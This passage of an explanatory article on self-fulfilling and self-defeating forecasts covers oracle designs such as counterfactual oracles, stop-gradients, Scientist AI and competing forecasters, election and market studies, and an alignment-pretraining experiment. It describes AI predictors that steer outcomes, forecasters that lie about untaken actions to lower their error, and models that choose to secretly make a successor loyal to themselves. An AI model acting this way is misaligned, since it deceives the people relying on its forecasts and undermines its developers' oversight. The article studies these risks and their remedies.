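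Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar bank example, with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The expected squared error is 0.09 at the outer two and 0.24 at the middle one. But the newspaper gets the lowest expected squared error, 0.054, by falsely announcing that a run is certain, which raises the risk to about 95 percent.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. He imagines a rich donor who has written a cheque for £1 million and is willing to give up to £2 million. The donor asks you to predict the gift and then gives one pound less than you predict. The only correct prediction is zero, regardless of the original cheque. If the donor instead gives one pound more than you predict, up to the limit, the only correct prediction is £2 million, again regardless of the cheque.

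This example depends on the donor's response having a slope of exactly 1, so that a discrepancy of one pound pushes the fixed point to the end of the range. If the donor split the difference between the original cheque and one pound less than your prediction, the correct prediction would be £999,999. Armstrong accepts that his donor is implausible. He worries more about a realistic case, in which a forecast suggests a new course of action. The owner of a modestly profitable company asks a trusted AI system to predict next year's profit. If the forecast is zero, the owner assumes disaster is coming and closes the company. If the forecast is ten million dollars, the owner puts everything into the one risky project that could earn that much, and the extra money makes it succeed. Either forecast could come true, and neither has to resemble what would have happened without it.

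### Steering that nobody planned

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is part of a debate about how a machine built only to predict could end up steering events. The machine may not need a plan to do this. Suppose a user often asks it what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. The machine learns which answers come true most often and gives those more often. The user's behaviour then becomes more regular, which makes the same answers even more accurate.

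The machine may not need a detailed model of its own influence. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a machine whose only model of itself is that "its predictions always seem to come true". Such a machine could treat its own upcoming prediction of an event as evidence that the event will happen.

A simple model trained only on old records seems unable to learn to steer outcomes, because its forecasts had no effect on those records. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways steering could still arise, though these are possibilities rather than observations of deployed systems. A more capable model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might choose whichever of many models scores best in use. A model might also behave differently once it can tell that its forecasts have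 effects.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to score a forecast only if nobody has seen it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions, and call an oracle scored this way a *counterfactual oracle*. On a small, random share of occasions, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. On all other occasions, the oracle gets a score of zero and is switched off before people read its answer.

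The oracle therefore can't gain anything by influencing its readers. Its best answer is what it expects would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a causal diagram in which the real world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

The drawback is that users read a sealed forecast as if it were a public one. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people see a forecast, the company earns 60 percent of the forecast plus 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. A company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8. A public forecast for that company would have had to be 10.5 to come true. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden answers but not for the published ones.

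*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to make the answers false by acting on them. A counterfactual oracle gives these users the warning they want by predicting what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. For example, it can tell a bank how likely a run would be in that case, and the bank can then act to prevent one.

The method also limits what users can ask. The automatic system must be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors give the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Users also can't safely ask a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

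*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases answers only in the model that the system uses for planning, so no real answers are lost. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly proposes asking for a forecast that assumes the answer has no influence. But if this assumption contradicts the system's training data, almost any probability could seem valid. The paper therefore adds a second copy of the system, which judges whether revealing the first copy's answer would cause harm but does not change that answer.

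### Training that ignores the forecast's own effect

Another remedy lets people read the forecasts but changes how the model learns from them. Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers it. In the example with R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the full loss falls as p rises, so training on it pushes the forecast up to 100 percent.

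A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat part of the calculation as a constant. If the developers apply it to the resulting probability q, the slope of the loss is 2(p − q), which equals p − 0.6. Training then raises any forecast below 60 percent, lowers any forecast above it, and settles at 60 percent, where the forecast matches the resulting probability. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson (2023) show that the equilibria of such training are fixed points, which makes them performatively stable. Ordinary training on one recorded outcome at a time has the same effect, because the calculation treats the outcome as a constant.

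This restores honesty but leaves the choice among true forecasts to chance. For the bank with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent, training in small steps from a forecast of 59 percent ends at 10, and training from 61 percent ends at 90. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than letting the model choose the forecast that scores better, but depositors still fare badly if the model happens to start at 61.

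The incentive to steer can also return when developers try many training settings and keep those with the lowest total loss, as they often do. This search favours settings that produce models that steer, even if each model's own training has a stop-gradient. Trial-and-error learning, in which the model tries various forecasts and repeats those that scored well, also restores the incentive.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole training process of Scientist AI, a proposed system. Training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it rewards or selects a predictor for what its forecasts bring about. The developers fix the data before training and may not choose between versions of the model by their accuracy after release, which prevents repeated searches from selecting a predictor that steers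 outcomes. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. *AI Safety* (2026) presents this as a difference from current frontier models.

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar loss, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. They argue, but do not prove, that both numbers are small, and they don't work out the algorithm for preparing the training data. The limit doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several such predictors. Outcomes observed after release may enter the data for the next training run, so the feedback described in the previous section could return between runs unless the data also record which forecasts people had seen.

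### Choosing a forecast openly for its effects

In the Scientist AI design, the predictor works out what would happen if each possible forecast were published, and a separate program decides which one to publish. If several forecasts would come true once published, the program chooses among them by written criteria that people can inspect. If none would, it can pick one that comes close. For the newspaper, the criterion might be "the fewest bank runs", which selects the forecast of 5 percent, and publishing that forecast deceives nobody because it is true.

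This requires knowing R for forecasts that nobody has published, and somebody has to decide on the criteria. Deciding is easy for the bank but not for an election in which either of two forecasts, each naming a different winner, would come true if published.

A forecaster can also leave the choice to the user by making *conditional forecasts*, one for each action the user might take. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If a forecaster predicts many infections, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections. If the forecaster predicts few infections, the government does nothing and there are many. Publishing either forecast makes it false, but the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" stays true when published, as long as it affects infections only through the government's decision.

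When a user chooses between actions based on forecasts, a forecaster scored with a proper scoring rule may gain by lying about the action the user doesn't take. Suppose a user wants a project to succeed, and plan A has a 50 percent chance of success while plan B has a 25 percent chance. An honest forecaster leads the user to plan A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that plan A has only a 20 percent chance, the user picks plan B, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the user never tries plan A.

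Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and scores each one by how much better it does than the other. If a lie moves the user to a more predictable plan, both forecasters benefit equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other. Suppose the user believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster is honest and the other says 20 percent for plan A, the user still chooses plan A, and the liar does 0.09 worse than the honest forecaster. Hudson proves that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can reward honesty without favouring particular outcomes.

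Hudson also tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models' accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off. With competition, both kept improving. In models that had already learned to manipulate the user, competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than a stop-gradient did. The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. The user must also describe the actions in enough detail. For example, if they ask only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence what they order.

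Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest conditional forecasts in general, and offer two other ways out. The user can pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out, which requires writing down exactly what the user values. Or the user can estimate the variance of the outcomes and subtract it from the loss, so that only the forecaster's error counts. If n outcomes follow the same forecast p, and the event happens in a share s of them, the corrected loss is

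(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

In the example with R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, this averages 0.04 for a forecast of 100 percent and zero for a forecast of 60 percent, so the true forecast now scores best. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so a newspaper writing about a single bank can't use it. It would also give "5 percent risk" and "95 percent risk" the same average score, so the newspaper would still need another way to choose between them.

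## Measured reactions to published forecasts

When a newspaper forecasts the risk of a run on a single bank, there is only one outcome to observe. If depositors are calm after reading "5 percent risk", the forecast may have calmed them, or they may have been calm already. Measuring their reaction requires comparing them with similar people who saw a different forecast or none.

### Why a successful warning looks false

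Suppose a hospital's model estimates a 40 percent risk of readmission for each of 1,000 patients. Nurses call all of them after they go home, and 250 are readmitted. The forecast looks too high by 15 percentage points. But the hospital's records would be the same whether the forecast was accurate and the calls prevented 150 readmissions, or the model overestimated the risk and the calls had no effect.

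Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that a model causes from changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population. Both can affect readmissions in the same year, so comparing this year with the year before the model was introduced doesn't settle whether the model caused a change.

The hospital can find out by hiding a random half of the patients' scores from the nurses. If 40 percent of the hidden half come back and 25 percent of the others do, the model was right and the calls worked. If 25 percent of both halves come back, the model was wrong and the calls did nothing. The return rate in the hidden half is what a correct sealed forecast would have been, and the difference between the two rates is the effect of publication.

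This gives only one point on the response function. To find others, the hospital would have to vary the scores nurses see, which would make some of them false. Hiding scores also means that some patients miss a call that might have helped them. Researchers therefore often use games played for small stakes, real forecasts that happen to disagree, or accidents that let some people but not others see a forecast.

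People who judge a forecaster usually can't see what would have happened without the forecast. When a teacher's warning frightens a student into passing, as in Levmore's example, the warning looks mistaken, and next year's students may ignore it and fail. This is the *prophet's paradox*, in which people heed a warning because they trust the forecaster, but can then lose that trust because the predicted harm didn't happen. It is the reverse of Henshel's prestige loop, in which accurate forecasts make later ones more influential. The economist Alex Tabarrok applies the idea to politicians, who may spend too little on precautions because they get little credit for preventing a disaster.

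A conditional forecast, such as "You will fail unless you study three hours a day", protects the forecaster's reputation, though it may frighten the student less than a flat prediction of failure. A flat prediction that proves wrong does not always damage the forecaster's credibility, since a student who passes may simply be grateful. Voters can judge precautions by comparing their city with a neighbouring one that took none, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit if extra police drive burglars into the next town.

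### Win probabilities and the decision to vote

Many experiments on published forecasts concern elections. Someone who thinks the result is already decided has less reason to vote, so a forecast of an easy win might reduce turnout. *What makes voters turn out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2018) tested this in small laboratory elections. Some participants were told nothing about the others' preferences, some were told which side probably had the majority, and the rest saw poll results. Turnout was significantly higher when participants expected a close result.

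News sites now often publish a candidate's probability of winning instead of an expected share of the vote. The two can give very different impressions of the same polls. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Participants saw the vote share of a candidate who shared their views, the equivalent probability of winning, or both. A 55 percent vote share corresponded to an 87 percent probability of winning.

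| What participants saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| "55 percent of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87 percent chance of winning" | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide. About 9 percent of those who saw only a probability confused it with the vote share, giving nearly the same number as their estimate of the vote share. But about 93 percent of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw.

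Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money, because stating an intention is free. Each of 1,171 participants started with $15 and played five rounds on a randomly chosen team. Voting cost $1, and participants gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast of their team's vote share and its probability of winning, both set at random.

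Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect. Participants seem to have judged only loosely whether their vote might matter. They were not calculating their best move, because a vote was worth its price only if it had more than a 25 percent chance of deciding the round.

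A forecast that lowers turnout can make the leader lose only if it discourages the leader's supporters more than the opponent's. If both sides' supporters stay home in equal proportion, the same candidate wins. In the game, the effect was about the same for teams that were ahead and teams that were behind. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts discouraged Hillary Clinton's supporters more in 2016, because the websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences. In an evenly divided state where 60 percent of each side normally votes, a 3.4-point fall in turnout on one side alone would make that side lose by about 3 percent of the vote. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 percent. This estimate assumes, however, that every supporter sees the forecast and reacts as people did in a game for a few dollars.

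The study started a public argument, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The forecaster Nate Silver had objected that people who see win probabilities are underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman couldn't find the basis for this, but the table above supports it. People who read "87 percent" put the chance at only 70 percent. However, the same people were overconfident about the margin, so Silver's point doesn't refute the study if people decide whether to vote by how close they expect the result to be.

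Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, raised a stronger objection. Four of their studies, with 854 people in total, found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Those studies had too few participants to detect a small effect, but the opposing evidence comes only from a game. Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

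### Real polls and real turnout

Official records show who voted, so researchers can send different polls to different people and check whether they voted. In *One in a Million* (2017), Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues did this for American elections for governor. To avoid false forecasts, they showed some voters the real poll with the narrowest gap between the candidates and others the real poll with the widest.

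The first experiment, in 2010, covered more than 16,000 voters in 13 states. Before seeing a poll, the median participant thought there was a 10 percent chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the election, which is far too high. Seeing a close poll raised participants' estimates by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Turnout did not change with these beliefs.

In 2014 the researchers sent postcards to about 80,000 households and found no significant difference in turnout between people who received a poll showing a close race and those who received one showing a wider margin. The sample was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points. Close elections have higher turnout, but the two experiments together suggest that voters' beliefs about closeness account for at most 13 percent of that pattern. Campaigns also work harder in close races, and newspapers cover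 them more.

Postcards are a weak way to deliver a forecast because many people throw them away unread, but this doesn't explain the 2010 result, when the researchers could see that beliefs had moved. The findings also conflict less with the voting game than they seem to, because Gerber and colleagues sent out polls, and forecast vote shares had no detectable effect in the game either. A field experiment that sent people win probabilities and then checked voting records would test the claim about 2016 much better.

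Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public*, came closer to real conditions by running their own forecasting website during the 2022 midterm elections. They recruited 1,327 people in 15 states, 1,020 of whom viewed a forecast for their state. They report that the forecasts slightly increased people's intention to take part in elections, the opposite of what happened in the game. But they did not measure this intention before participants saw a forecast, and they had no comparison group that saw none. The study is better evidence about how different charts affect trust and emotion than about whether forecasts change turnout.

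### Voting after the exit polls in Peru

An accident in Peru shows how published figures can affect which candidate people choose. On Sunday, 12 April 2026, ballot materials failed to reach 13 polling places in southern Lima, so the 55,261 people registered there had to vote on Monday. At six o'clock on Sunday evening, the polling firms Datum and Ipsos had published estimates of the result. Both put Keiko Fujimori first, but they disagreed about who was second, and the top two candidates would go on to a second round.

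*Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) compared the 13 places with 39 nearby ones that voted on Sunday and had similar past results, ages, education and incomes. The table's last column gives the estimated effect of voting on Monday, in percentage points of all registered voters.

| Candidate | Datum estimate | Ipsos estimate | Effect of voting on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
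| Fujimori | 16.5% | 16.6% | +0.8 |
| López Aliaga | 12.8% | 11.0% | +3.9 |
| Nieto | 11.6% | 10.7% | +11.2 |
| Belmont | 10.5% | 11.8% | −2.8 |
| Sánchez | 10.0% | 12.1% | +1.2 |
| López Chau | 8.6% | 7.1% | −2.9 |
| Álvarez | 7.1% | 7.0% | −4.4 |
| All others | 22.9% | 23.7% | −9.9 |

The change for Fujimori is too small to distinguish from zero. Jorge Nieto's support more than doubled, from about 10 percent of registered voters in the comparison places to about 21 percent, which put him ahead of Fujimori there. He gained in all 13 places.

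These voters moved from candidates with little chance to some of those who might still come second. They fit neither of the two types in Simon's work on election forecasts, since bandwagon voters would have moved to Fujimori and underdog voters to the smallest parties. The estimates were therefore self-fulfilling for the smallest parties, whose support shrank further, and self-defeating for the order of the leading candidates. Too few people voted on Monday to affect the national result much, and Roberto Sánchez reached the second round with Fujimori.

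The main weakness is that Monday's voters differed from Sunday's in much more than their access to the exit polls. They had to vote on a working day, after the authorities had announced relief from the fine for not voting and released partial official results. Ricardo Belmont lost support even though Ipsos had placed him third, close behind Sánchez. The press had reported that he had not turned up to vote and had health problems, which may explain the loss. Gallardo and colleagues therefore treat their figures as the effect of voting a day late, not of the polls alone. Still, voting on a working day is unlikely to explain why so many people chose Nieto.

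Turnout also seems to have dropped in Peru, by 5.8 percentage points, but the estimate is no longer statistically significant when the researchers leave out certain polling places. Westwood and colleagues cite a similar natural experiment in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Both figures are far above the 0.8-point limit from the postcards. An exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a survey taken weeks earlier, and everybody hears about it at once.

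### Stock-market patterns after publication

Financial economists publish forecasts too. A paper may report, for example, that shares that rose over the past year tend to keep rising. If investors read this and buy such shares early, they push up the price, leaving less profit for anyone who buys later.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 patterns that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the years each original study covered, profits from these patterns were 26 percent lower between the end of the study's data and its publication, and 58 percent lower after publication.

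The middle period works like a sealed forecast, since the pattern had been found but few investors could have read about it. Profits fell anyway because researchers who search through many patterns will publish some whose profits were partly luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern from the research. By this estimate the forecasts were only partly self-defeating, since more than two fifths of the original profit remained.

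Nobody chose at random which patterns to publish, so other changes over the same years, such as cheaper trading, could have contributed to their decline. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) studied 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, so publication alone is not enough to cause a decline. Jacobs and Müller suggest that obstacles to trading protect the patterns in other countries. Some published patterns may also never have existed, in which case publication could not have weakened them. In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) found that 65 percent of 452 published patterns failed an ordinary test of statistical significance once they reduced the influence of very small companies.

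### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Public services often make forecasts they hope will turn out false. Wisconsin's schools use a statistical system to estimate which pupils are at risk of not finishing high school, so that staff can help them in time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates this system using nearly ten years of records.

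The system sorted pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for being labelled high risk. These pupils are nearly identical except for the label, so a difference in their graduation rates should come from the warning. The warnings may have raised graduation by a few percent, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far from the cut-off.

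High accuracy does not necessarily mean that a warning system is working. If schools had acted on every warning and their help had worked, many of the pupils at highest risk would have graduated, and the forecasts would have looked inaccurate. The forecasts may have stayed accurate partly because they had so little effect. The researchers also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently based on pupils' schools and districts, without scoring individuals. If those surroundings are the main cause of dropping out, a warning about one pupil gives a teacher little to act on.

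### Predictions in the training data of AI systems

Predictions about AI can reach the systems they describe through training data. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. This text includes novels about machines that turn on people, as well as research papers that warn of such behaviour. A model trained on it might behave as the text says AI systems behave.

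*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about one percent of the total and described AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved as their developers intended in one model's documents and did not in the other's.

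The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' intentions.

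| Training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even in scenarios they did not cover, while those about bad behaviour had a small effect, and only in the scenarios they covered.

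Developers normally give a model further training to make it helpful and safe. After this training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. The evidence that favourable descriptions of AI are self-fulfilling is therefore much stronger than the evidence that gloomy ones are.

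Training was too expensive to repeat with different random starting points, so the researchers can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The models are also small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The invented documents both predict what an AI system will do and explain why it rejected the alternative, so the model may have learned from good examples, much as it learns grammar.

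Training adjusted these models' parameters until the models reproduced the text more closely, and this produced the behaviour. They then responded to the scenarios without seeing a forecast, whereas the runner with the fitness app saw each day's figure before she decided.

Training on a text mostly pulls a model towards what the text describes, although later training can reverse this. A forecast that a system reads while it is choosing can make it more or less likely to act as forecast, depending on what it is trying to do. Researchers could measure the effect of reading a forecast by taking one finished model, telling it in some trials that observers expect it to choose a particular action, and withholding the forecast in others. Because the model's training would be the same in every trial, any difference in its choices would come from reading the forecast.
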